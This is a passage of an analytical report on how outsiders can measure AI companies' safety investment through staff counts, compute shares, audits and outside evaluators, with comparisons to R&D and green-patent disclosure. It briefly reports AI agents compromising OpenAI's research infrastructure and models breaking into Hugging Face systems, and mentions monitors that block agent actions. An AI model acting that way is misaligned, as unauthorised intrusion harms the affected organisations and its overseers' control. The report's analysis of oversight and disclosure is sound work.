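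Trust-and-safety work is a bigger problem for these counts. Reviewing abusive content and banning users protects the public, so it is safety investment, but it isn't safety research. Suppose a company with 40 alignment researchers and 160 moderators hires 40 more moderators. Its safety headcount rises by 20 percent, but its alignment research stays the same. The total would badly mislead a forecaster who cares about controlling future systems, so analysts should report the two groups separately.

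Many people also work on safety only part of the time, and how much they do can change quickly. In July 2026, after AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for about two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), research teams rearranged their work to fit a more secure environment, and most of the experiments of this kind on its newest class of models were meant to test safety and security improvements. Researchers who normally make models more capable were probably doing a lot of safety work in those weeks, which a headcount would have missed because nobody's job title changed.

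Contractors and outside fellows rarely appear in staff counts either. Denain and Hutcheson found that xAI had 27 open roles for people who produce or label data, while the other companies had none and tend to outsource this work. If some of that labelling trains models to refuse dangerous requests, it counts as staff at xAI and as spending on suppliers elsewhere. Fellows can be missing from a company's list even when they write safety papers with its staff, or they can be counted twice, by the company and by the fellowship programme.

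Profiles go out of date as well. Babina and colleagues collected their résumés in July 2021 but used only the years up to 2018, because people are slow to update them. An equally cautious analyst in December 2026 would ignore everything after about June 2024. That is probably too strict for well-known AI researchers, who often announce a new job on social media within days. But people who leave a company may not edit their profiles until they have found another job, so a fall in safety staff will tend to show up in profiles late.

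### Departures and closed teams

Departures get more attention than hires, especially at OpenAI. Around half of the company's safety-focused staff left in the few months before August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Some of the best-known leavers thought the company's priorities had changed. Jan Leike, who led a team working on the alignment of superintelligent AI, said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of human-level AI were "being increasingly marginalized".

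Losing half of a group in a few months is far more than ordinary turnover, so this is good evidence that OpenAI's safety staff shrank in 2024, at least for a time. It's weak evidence about how many the company has now, because it could have replaced them. The number of staff at the end of a period is:

staff at end = staff at start + hires + transfers in − departures − transfers out

Press reports mostly cover departures, which are only one of these terms. A hypothetical company with 200 safety staff and 15 percent annual turnover would lose 30 people a year. A journalist could write about a departure about every two weeks while the team stayed the same size. Departures from one company may also be gains for another. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both went to Anthropic, so the field kept their work.

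Team closures are even harder to interpret. Gizmodo lists several at OpenAI, starting with Leike's Superalignment team, which the company had created alongside its 2023 promise of computing power and dissolved in May 2024. OpenAI also closed its AGI readiness team, whose leader, Miles Brundage, left that October. Kolter replied in court that other teams were doing some of the two teams' research, so it is unclear how much of it had stopped.

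In February 2026 OpenAI closed its seven-person mission alignment team and moved all its members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Gizmodo treats the team as a likely successor to Superalignment, but Platformer describes its purpose as promoting the company's mission of making AI benefit everyone. If Platformer is right, the team may never have done much safety research. An analyst who counted people by team name would record a loss of seven alignment staff, even though none had left the company and few of them may have been doing technical alignment work.

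Two larger changes followed that summer. In July OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that this was the second such merger in less than two years. Then the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, quotes the company's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety.

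Both accounts of Preparedness say that senior staff are now responsible for separate subjects, and Constantin reports that nobody appears to have lost a job. A staff count taken right after the change would be the same under either account. The accounts differ on whether a team still looks at all the risks together, which may well matter for safety but can't be settled by counting people.

The best evidence of whether a reorganisation changed the effort spent on safety would be a dated staff list showing each person's team and share of time spent on safety before and after it, and which posts the company refilled. OpenAI has not published one. Outsiders can partly reconstruct it for a small group by following each person. If the safety work moved to other teams, the same people should keep producing safety research or evaluations, and the new teams should advertise for replacements. If the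 work was cut, more of them should move to products or capability research, or leave.

There is a little evidence of this kind for Preparedness. On August 7, about a week after the reported closure, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early signs that it might have critical cyber capabilities under the company's Preparedness Framework. Someone was evidently still doing the assessments, but the tests may have been planned before the reorganisation. Regular assessments over the following year would be more convincing.

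In the autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, while the researchers warned that their dismissal would make others afraid to raise concerns. Three people are about 1.5 percent of 200, so the direct effect on staff time is tiny. If the researchers are right, the larger effect is to make the remaining staff less useful, which a headcount does not measure.

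### When AI agents do part of the research

Until recently, two people with similar jobs supplied roughly similar amounts of labour, but AI agents have made this much less true. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the humans' working time.

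An agent's day isn't necessarily worth a person's day. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and people still did nearly all of the high-level planning. If an agent-workday is worth a fraction w of a human workday, then:

effective effort = staff × (1 + 3.1w)

Each person supplies 1.31 days of effort per day if w is 0.1, and 2.55 if w is 0.5. A research group that kept the same staff while taking up agents at this rate could therefore have increased its effort by between 31 and 155 percent, and a staff count would show no change.

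Agents can also make safety's share of staff a misleading measure of its share of effort. Suppose 10 of a company's 100 researchers work on safety, each using one agent-workday per day, while the other 90 use four each. If an agent-workday counts as half a human workday, the safety staff supply 15 days of effort and the others 270, so safety gets about 5 percent of the effort with 10 percent of the people. If safety researchers used agents more than the others, headcount would understate safety's share instead. OpenAI's figures cover its whole research organisation, including managers and people who maintain infrastructure, so we can't tell from them whether safety researchers use agents more or less than their colleagues.

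Agent use within the company is very uneven. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used over $600 of computing a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. Over 250 working days, those come to over $150,000 and over $1.75 million a year. If the top tenth use at least $7,000 each a day and the next four tenths at least $600, the average is at least $940 a day, or $235,000 a year. For comparison, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher in biological and chemical risks.

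### From a headcount to a spending range

Kolter's figure of 200 people gives a rough range for OpenAI's annual spending on safety staff and their agents. The low case uses the bottom of the $245,000 to $285,000 salary range in Anthropic's chemical weapons advert, because OpenAI's safety teams include policy staff as well as researchers. The high case uses the top of OpenAI's own range. The fraction of time staff spend on safety and the multiplier for shares, benefits and offices are assumptions.

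| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 200 |
| Share of time spent on safety | 60% | 100% |
| Full-time equivalents | 120 | 200 |
| Base salary | $245,000 | $445,000 |
| Multiplier for shares, benefits and offices | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| **Staff cost** | **$38 million** | **$223 million** |
| Agent use per full-time equivalent | $37,500 | $235,000 |
| **Agent cost** | **$5 million** | **$47 million** |
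| **Total** | **$43 million** | **$270 million** |

The low figure for agents is based on the median researcher's use, on the assumption that it costs OpenAI a quarter of the customer price. The high figure is based on the minimum average use at the full price. Neither total includes the chips that safety staff use for experiments, which could cost more than the staff do.

The high total is about six times the low one, even though both start from the same headcount. Better information about pay would narrow this gap the most, because salary and the multiplier together account for a factor of about 3.5. Starting from the public tally's 25 people instead of Kolter's 200 would divide both totals by eight, so an outsider should settle who counts as safety staff before refining the salary estimates.

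As with papers, changes at one company are easier to interpret. If OpenAI reported 240 safety staff next year, up from 200 under the same definition, and pay stayed similar, its spending on their salaries would probably have risen by about 20 percent, whichever column is closer to the truth. But Mentat mentions a report that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If it did, the 240 would be a much smaller fraction of the company than the 200 were.

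## What companies report about themselves and how it can be checked

Zico Kolter put OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 in court testimony, where lying is a crime. Companies make most of their statements about safety investment in blog posts, interviews and social media, where the consequences of a false statement are much milder. A self-report deserves more weight when lying would have serious consequences and when the claim is precise enough to be proved wrong.

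### Four kinds of self-report

| Kind | Example | What a false statement usually costs |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power | Reputation and perhaps staff, once people notice |
| One-off figure | Anthropic's 6 percent for one week of July 2026 | Reputation, if an insider or auditor contradicts it |
| Regular disclosure | Anthropic's annual Public Benefit Report | The same, but the company also has to keep the story consistent every year |
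| Legally binding filing | A share prospectus | Lawsuits from investors, fines, and prosecution for deliberate lies |

A regular disclosure is harder to fake than a one-off figure because readers can compare each edition with the last and can usually spot a change of method. Anthropic (2026) says it will publish its Public Benefit Report every year. But the company organized the report around goals, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety and spreading AI's benefits, rather than around budgets.

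Legal penalties probably make statements about safety more reliable but also rarer. A lawyer checking a prospectus has reason to delete any number that the law doesn't require, and no American law seems to require companies to disclose their safety budgets. Penalties also have little effect on vague claims. A company can say almost anywhere that it takes safety seriously, which is a problem for scorecards such as the AI Safety Index that rely partly on companies' own answers.

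### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. In May 2024, just after the company dissolved the Superalignment team that led this work, Fortune reported that OpenAI had never delivered the compute. About half a dozen people familiar with the team said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team's total use never came close to 20 percent. Jan Leike, who resigned that month, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

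Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do, but didn't mention the 20 percent. That July a group of US senators asked whether OpenAI would keep the pledge. Altman then wrote on X that the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as what it had said a year earlier.

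It wasn't quite the same promise. "Safety efforts" could include content filters for ChatGPT, which have little to do with superintelligence. But Altman dropped the words "secured to date", so the new version could cover chips that OpenAI bought later, which would make it much bigger in absolute terms.

The original wording was ambiguous too. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and doubled the amount every year. It could have kept its promise in at least two ways, with very different results for safety's share:

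| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,500 |
| Share if safety gets 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| Share if safety gets 5 units a year, 20 in all | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

On the less generous reading, a team that used 5 percent of the company's compute in its first year would have been on schedule, despite never coming close to 20 percent. The Fortune report therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, and the four years don't end until July 2027. But it would be odd for OpenAI to refuse the team's requests if it was already providing everything it had promised, and closing the team after ten months makes it hard to believe that the company was on schedule. OpenAI probably gave the team much less than most readers of the pledge expected.

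The main penalty was bad publicity, at a time when many of OpenAI's safety staff were leaving anyway. An outsider who used the pledge in 2023 to measure the company's safety investment would have overestimated it for most of a year before any contrary evidence appeared.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic's September 2026 figure is more useful because it describes compute the company had already used. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that safety research took about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July. It also gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its agents.

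Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of research compute, which leaves out the chips that serve customers. If research took half of Anthropic's compute, the same safety work would be 3 percent of the total. The imaginary company in Gan's model starts by giving safety 9 percent of its research compute, though Gan, unlike Anthropic, didn't have to decide how to classify thousands of real projects.

Anthropic calls its 6 percent estimate conservative because it excludes safety classifiers and work that improves both safety and capability. This mixed work could easily take up more than 6 percent. If it took another 10 percent of AI R&D compute, Anthropic could have counted all of it as safety and reported 16 percent.

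Some of the company's monitoring may be missing as well. One Anthropic system checks its AI agents' actions before they take them, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, according to IT之家. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers. Both systems are clearly safety investments, but Anthropic may have treated them like classifiers and left them out.

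News accounts disagree about what a second figure in the disclosure, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 reports it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports it as the share of AI R&D compute that goes to AI-driven research of every kind, which would not measure safety work. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the compute available to AI research agents, which would be a reason to measure how much they use. If IT之家 is right, safety's share of AI-driven research is twice its share of research in general, so counting staff may understate the effort on safety. Neither reading is certain enough to base an estimate on.

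Measuring only a single week is a bigger weakness. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of compute out of 100, and the next week the company starts a training run that needs another 50. Safety's share falls to 4 percent, even though safety research still uses 6 units. The share may have risen at OpenAI that summer, when it paused one kind of training for two weeks while it hardened its research systems and tested them for weaknesses. A figure from one of those weeks might have made OpenAI look unusually devoted to safety. A company could also choose to report its best week, though there's no sign that Anthropic did.

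One reason to trust the 6 percent figure is that Anthropic would have looked better if it had counted the mixed work. But a low starting figure could also benefit Anthropic, because it would make any later shift towards safety look larger. Anthropic published the figure days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down together, and it expects its numbers to change if they do.

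Anthropic describes its measurements as prototypes. IT之家 reports that the company believes comparisons between companies require common methods and independent verification. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its internal risk assessment teams, so that they can verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures like these.

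The evaluators would have to check judgements as well as arithmetic. To estimate AI's part in research, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude then investigated how staff had carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude graded how much the AI had done. If Anthropic classified its compute in a similar way, the safety share would depend on what a model classified as safety research.

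### Why OpenAI's 20 percent overhead is a different measure

A month before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI published a figure more than three times as high, though it applies only to the company's riskiest work. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a new monitoring system for this work after its models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a code-hosting firm. The system adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers. OpenAI said it wouldn't bill customers for the extra compute.

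That 20 percent is an overhead, so its share of all compute depends on how much work the system covers. If OpenAI monitors a fraction f of its other computing work, then:

monitoring's share of all compute = 0.2f / (1 + 0.2f)

| Work covered | Monitoring's share of all compute |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 16.7% |

Even if OpenAI monitored everything, the share would be below 20 percent. Since the system is for the riskiest work, the real share is probably much lower.

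The companies also counted different activities. Anthropic counted research but not classifiers, while OpenAI counted monitoring but not research. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute, including 6 for safety research, and another 6 to monitor the riskiest 30. It could honestly report a monitoring overhead of 20 percent (6 out of 30), a safety research share of 5.7 percent (6 out of 106), or a combined safety share of 11.3 percent (12 out of 106).

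| Figure | What it counts | Percentage of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20% (2023) | Aligning superintelligence | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years |
| OpenAI, at least 20% (2024) | Safety efforts across the company | The company's computing resources | Not stated |
| OpenAI, about 20% (2026) | Monitoring | Compute cost of the work covered | From August 2026 |
| Anthropic, about 6% (2026) | Safety research, without mixed work or classifiers | AI R&D compute | One week in July 2026 |

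OpenAI has now used a figure of roughly 20 percent for three different quantities. The monitoring figure is evidence that OpenAI started paying for a kind of safety work that paper counts and patent searches would mostly miss. It is not evidence that the company kept its 2023 promise, although a reader who remembered only "20 percent" might think so.

OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. Safety delays like this could be very expensive, but none of the percentages includes their cost.

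### Securities filings and SB 53

Anthropic's 2026 securities filing ought to be the most reliable source, because investors can sue over a materially false statement in it, but it does not seem to contain a figure for safety spending. Anthropic's shared pool of chips would make such a figure hard to produce. No OpenAI filing seems to contain a safety figure either.

R&D World puts Anthropic's R&D spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, more than Merck, Eli Lilly or Pfizer spent on ongoing R&D, but doesn't give a separate figure for safety. Safety took 6 percent of compute in one week of July. If it took the same share of all R&D spending, Anthropic spent about $580 million on safety in the first half of the year. Safety's share of salaries may well be higher, though, because safety research often needs less compute than capability research.

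From 2027, American accounting rules will require listed companies to break down R&D and their other main expenses into staff pay, depreciation and a few other types. That should help outsiders estimate how much of an AI company's R&D budget goes to staff. But the categories won't show how much of that pay goes to safety researchers.

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It doesn't require them to publish what they spend on safety or how they divide their compute.

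The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. A false claim about safety spending might fall under that rule, though nobody seems to have tested this. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic spends that much on R&D in less than half an hour, at the rate R&D World reports, so the embarrassment of breaking the law would probably deter it more than the fine.

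### Auditing compute

Lifland wants outside auditors to check companies' reports on their compute. Lifland explains that an auditor would have to establish both that the company uses its visible compute as it claims and that it has no hidden compute. Good records of one data centre are of little use if the company does half its research in another that the auditor doesn't know about.

Larsen and Dean propose a scheme with four steps:

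1. The company logs every computing job, with the chip-hours it used and details such as who ran it, when, and on what kind of chip. Research jobs also carry a record of their code and data.
2. The company converts the different chips into a common unit, estimates how much capacity sat idle, and sorts the jobs into capability work and everything else. AI does some of the sorting and people do the rest.
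3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, known mistakes and estimated error. It also describes about 30 projects from outside the capability category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute.
4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

The random sample is a strength of the scheme because the company can't choose which projects to show. Suppose 10 percent of the compute in the sampled category is actually capability work. The chance that at least one of 30 projects is mislabelled is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. If only 2 percent is mislabelled, the chance falls to about 45 percent. Readers also have to recognise a mislabelled project from its description. If they do so half the time, the chance of catching at least one when 10 percent is mislabelled is 79 percent.

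Misclassification is still the main weakness. The auditor can measure chip-hours, but deciding whether a project makes models more capable takes judgement, and the company writes most of the evidence. Projects can be misclassified without anyone lying. If safety projects get chips more easily, researchers will start to describe their work as safety, much as a company can change a paper's classification by rewriting its abstract. Westover and Sheffield accept that the boundary is too fuzzy to measure perfectly, so they aim for a definition that holds up when companies reframe their work.

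Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method would withstand a company determined to cheat. They claim stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. That may be good enough for a limit on capability research, which takes 64 percent of compute in their mock disclosure, but it's much less useful for measuring safety. The same disclosure gives 4 percent to research outside the capability category, so if the error is 6 percent of all compute, the true figure could be from zero to 10 percent.

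A limit on capability research would also give companies a new reason to exaggerate their safety work, because calling a capability project "safety" would get them permission to run it. At present, doing so gives them a slightly better image. The safety share could become less reliable just as auditors started to check it, unless they were good at spotting mislabelled projects.

Even a perfect audit of this kind would not measure safety investment exactly. Larsen and Dean put mixed work in the capability category, so the remaining research excludes some safety work, and it can also include work unrelated to safety. For a safety figure, an auditor would need at least three categories: safety, mixed and other.

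The scheme's best feature may be that it would push companies to find out exactly how much compute safety gets, which few people inside them may have a reason to do today. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish the shares in their SB 53 frameworks first, and later where penalties are heavier, such as in their financial disclosures. They expect that a chief executive who could be liable for a false number would have staff check it carefully.

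Publication matters as much as the audit for outsiders such as investors and job seekers, who would learn nothing from an audit that only the regulator saw. Lifland wants public disclosure but considers it less necessary than verification, since a regulator could enforce a limit using confidential figures.

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

No company has yet adopted an audit like this, but Anthropic and OpenAI have let some outside evaluators work inside their companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR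 took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR was not measuring investment in safety, but anyone doing so would also start with compute and headcount, so METR has already had access to some of the relevant kinds of data.

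Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state that Anthropic had used this right and whether the findings depended on what was removed. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said this was confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

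The share of compute spent on safety might fare better in this process than METR's evidence did. It reveals little about how to build a model, and Anthropic has already published one such figure. The total compute behind it is more sensitive, since a competitor could use it to estimate the size of Anthropic's research programme. Outsiders might therefore get a verified percentage without a verified figure for the amount of compute it represents.

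An evaluator can also catch a statement that is accurate but misleading. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR saw the private version of the report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reported safety share could mislead in the same way, since "less than 10 percent" would be true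 of both 2 percent and 9 percent.

OpenAI's evaluators have narrower tasks. In September the company set out four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle is that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

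None of these tasks seems to cover safety spending. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. Both could show whether OpenAI's safety work is any good, which arguably matters more than what it costs. But the results won't show how much OpenAI spends, because a company can spend a lot on poor tests or very little on good ones.

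The evaluators may not see everything they need even for those tasks. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, and thinks the company chose good partners. In December, Apollo Research said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, the change could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. Apollo had secured the right to explain the limits of its work in public, which may be why outsiders know about the restriction.

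Anthropic's plan comes closest to a check on safety investment, because its outside evaluators are supposed to monitor measurements like the 6 percent figure. To do that properly, they would need to choose the weeks themselves, see how the company classified its largest projects, and learn how much compute went to mixed work and classifiers. They could then publish the safety share as a range, calculated with and without the mixed work, while keeping the projects confidential.

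## How public records and company reports have compared in other industries

Nobody seems to have checked an AI company's figure for safety spending against its patents, papers and hires. Researchers have made similar checks in other industries, comparing companies' published accounts with outsiders' records of what those companies do. Their results give some idea of how much the two can differ.

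### Firms that leave research spending blank

Many listed companies leave R&D spending out of their accounts, and researchers have often treated the blank as zero. Koh and Reeb (2015) tested this assumption against patent records in *Missing R&D*. Of the firms that left R&D blank, 10.5 percent had applied for and received patents, 14 times the rate among firms that reported zero, which was below 1 percent. A reported zero was therefore usually believable, and much more informative than a blank.

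Excluding the top 5 to 10 percent, firms that filed patents but did not report R&D had patent filings similar to those of firms that did report it.

Patents don't show why these firms didn't report R&D, so Koh and Reeb also looked at firms that had to change auditor for reasons outside their control. A new auditor doesn't alter how much research a firm does, at least not straight away. Yet firms that had patents but hadn't reported R&D became more likely to report it after the change, which suggests that some of the missing figures were accounting choices.

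Koh, Reeb and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Innovation Around the World*, extended the comparison to 37,272 listed firms in 29 countries from 1999 to 2012:

| | All countries | North America |
|---|---|---|
| Reports R&D, has patents | 10% | 18% |
| Reports R&D, no patents | 25% | 28% |
| Doesn't report R&D, has patents | 4% | 5% |
| Doesn't report R&D, no patents | 61% | 49% |

In North America, 39 percent of the cases with reported R&D also had patents (18 of 46), compared with 9 percent of the cases without reported R&D (5 of 54). A lack of patents is therefore some evidence that a firm does less research, but not strong evidence that it does none.

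The patent records also had gaps. Among US firms that reported R&D, 69 percent had never applied for a patent at the US office, but only 43 percent had never applied at any of the 30 offices in the study. About a quarter of these firms had therefore applied only at other offices, and a search of the US office alone would miss them. Anthropic's papers were similarly missing from OpenAlex.

### What goes wrong when a blank becomes a zero

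Treating missing figures as zeros can create patterns that don't exist. Suppose ten AI companies each spend $10 million a year on safety, but only the five listed on a stock exchange publish the figure. An analyst who enters zeros for the five private companies will calculate that listed companies spend $10 million more each, and may conclude that going public makes companies care about safety.

Dropping companies with missing data causes different problems. When Koh and colleagues kept only the cases with both R&D and patents, their sample shrank from 333,920 yearly observations to 26,273, and the remaining firms were far less profitable than the full set. Canada, Australia and Denmark then ranked too high for innovation, while Taiwan, Austria and Korea ranked too low. The choice of method also changed estimates of how innovation relates to a firm's growth, sometimes from positive to negative.

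Ratios are even less reliable. Dividing patents by R&D spending gives a quarter of the firms in the global sample a score of zero, because they report spending but have no patents. Another 4 percent appear almost infinitely productive. A ratio of safety papers to reported safety staff would have the same flaw, because a company that kept its safety research secret would appear unproductive.

*Deleting Unreported Innovation* (2021), a later paper from the same project, tested six ways of handling the gaps. Entering zeros gave biased results, even when the analyst added a marker for firms with missing data. Excluding firms without patents was especially bad and led to false positives. The paper recommends multiple imputation. In this method, the analyst fills each gap several times with plausible values based on other data about the firm, repeats the analysis each time and pools the results.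 The spread between the repeats shows how much uncertainty the gaps add.

This method would be hard to apply to AI safety because it needs many similar companies that do report. Anthropic's 6 percent of AI R&D compute is about the only figure of its kind, and nobody can sensibly predict a dozen companies' shares from a single figure.

The reason a figure is missing also matters, but the paper's *Internet Appendix* points out that analysts can rarely be sure of it. If companies with low safety spending are the most likely to hide it, estimates based on the companies that report will be too high. In 2016, Koh and colleagues suggested a Heckman model for gaps that depend on such hidden differences. It estimates a firm's decision to report together with the amount. This model also needs data on many firms.

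### Green patents at energy companies

Environmental research is a closer parallel to AI safety, because it also aims to reduce harm that may come from a company's own products. *The ESG-Innovation Disconnect* (Cohen, Gurun and Nguyen, 2020) compares companies' green patents with their environmental ratings, which many investors use to choose shares. The ratings depend partly on companies' self-reports. Sustainalytics, the study's main supplier of ratings, looks at a company's environmental policies and how openly it reports, as well as its performance.

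The February 2024 revision covers about 3 million US patents that 11,397 listed firms received between 1980 and 2020. Cohen, Gurun and Nguyen used an OECD classification to identify green patents, which made up 7.76 percent of the total. The ratings cover 2008 to 2020.

Energy firms devoted 12.11 percent of their patenting to green technology, compared with 5.2 percent for other industries with green patents. Yet their environmental scores were almost 9 points lower than other firms', in a sample where the average was 57. Among energy firms, those with more green patents had even lower scores. An investor who relied on these scores would have avoided some of the firms most active in green patenting.

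Five oil companies (ExxonMobil, Shell, BP, ConocoPhillips and Chevron) are among the top 50 holders of green patents, but their combined 9,343 are only about 4 percent of the green patents in the sample. The energy sector, which ranks second among sectors, also includes mining companies and electric utilities, so its 12.11 percent isn't a figure for oil companies alone.

The size of the lead depends on the calculation, as a comparison with the June 2022 version shows:

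| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Patents from | 1980–2017 | 1980–2020 |
| Green patents divided by | All patents | Logarithm of the firm's market value |
| Energy sector | 22.25% | 12.11% |
| Comparison figure | 8.30% | 5.2% |
| Energy relative to average industry, before 2004 | 2.52 times | 3.65 times |
| Energy relative to average industry, after 2004 | 2.83 times | 1.46 times |

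The 2024 version calls its percentages shares of patenting, but they aren't, because each is a number divided by the logarithm of market value. Energy firms are well ahead in both versions, so that finding looks fairly solid. The trend in their lead doesn't look solid, because the lead grows after 2004 in one version and shrinks by more than half in the other.

### Objections to the green patent results

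Cohen, Gurun and Nguyen found evidence against the idea that energy firms file many trivial green patents to improve their image. In the 2022 version of their paper, energy firms' green patents had about 9 percent more citations than other green patents, and 74 percent of those citations came from outside the energy industry. The firms had also developed over 97 percent of the patents themselves. The patenting did not begin as a response to environmental ratings either. Exxon researchers received an important solar cell patent in 1978, while the term "ESG" (environmental, social and governance) dates from 2004.

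Cohen, Gurun and Nguyen found that the energy sector's lead remained after they controlled for firm size, age and R&D spending. Size could otherwise have explained the lead, since energy companies tend to be big and big companies patent more. The researchers also found less sign in energy than in other industries that firms were using overlapping patents to keep competitors out.

The worry that some "green" patents help companies keep burning fossil fuels is harder to dismiss. In *The CO2 Question*, Bolton, Kacperczyk and Wiedemann (2023) point out that the classification used in *The ESG-Innovation Disconnect* tends to include patents for using fossil fuels more efficiently. They put those patents in a separate "brown efficiency" category and studied 2.3 million firms worldwide from 2005 to 2020. Within each sector, companies with higher emissions did less green research.

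That can be true even if the energy sector leads overall. For example, green patents might make up 10 percent of all patents at a high-emission energy firm and 20 percent at a low-emission one, compared with 2 percent at a high-emission carmaker and 4 percent at a low-emission one. Both energy firms have a larger green share than either carmaker, but within each industry the higher-emission firm has the smaller share.

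Bolton and colleagues also found that green patents didn't predict lower emissions one, three or five years later. Brown efficiency patents did predict lower emissions relative to sales, but sales grew enough for total emissions to rise. These findings matter more for climate policy than for measuring investment, because research that fails to cut emissions still costs money.

The 2022 version contains a partial reply on fossil fuels. Cohen, Gurun and Nguyen repeated their test using only patents on climate-friendly ways to generate, transmit or distribute energy, and the energy sector's focus was still almost three times that of other industries. But this narrower category may include cleaner ways of burning fuel. They also found that energy firms with a higher share of green patents generated more alternative energy. That result may not apply to oil companies, because their energy sector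 includes electric utilities, which build wind farms and dams as part of their ordinary business.

It would be better to read the patents. *Seeing Through Green* (2025) uses patent text to identify "true green" patents and compares them with the broader official classes. Even with official classes, then, researchers still disagree about which patents belong in them.

### What four oil companies wrote and what they spent

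Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022), in *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*, compared the companies' words with their behaviour from 2009 to 2020. They used three measures:

1. How often 39 terms such as "climate" and "renewable" appeared in annual reports, relative to the length of the report.
2. A yearly score on 25 indicators, of which 14 covered pledges and disclosure and 11 covered actions. A company got +1 for supporting the move to clean energy, −1 for working against it, and 0 if there was no evidence.
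3. Financial and production data, including spending on clean energy and on finding and extracting oil and gas.

| | BP | Shell | Chevron | ExxonMobil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the terms | Sharp rise | Sharp rise | No noticeable rise | Unclear |
| Pledged net-zero emissions by end of 2020 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
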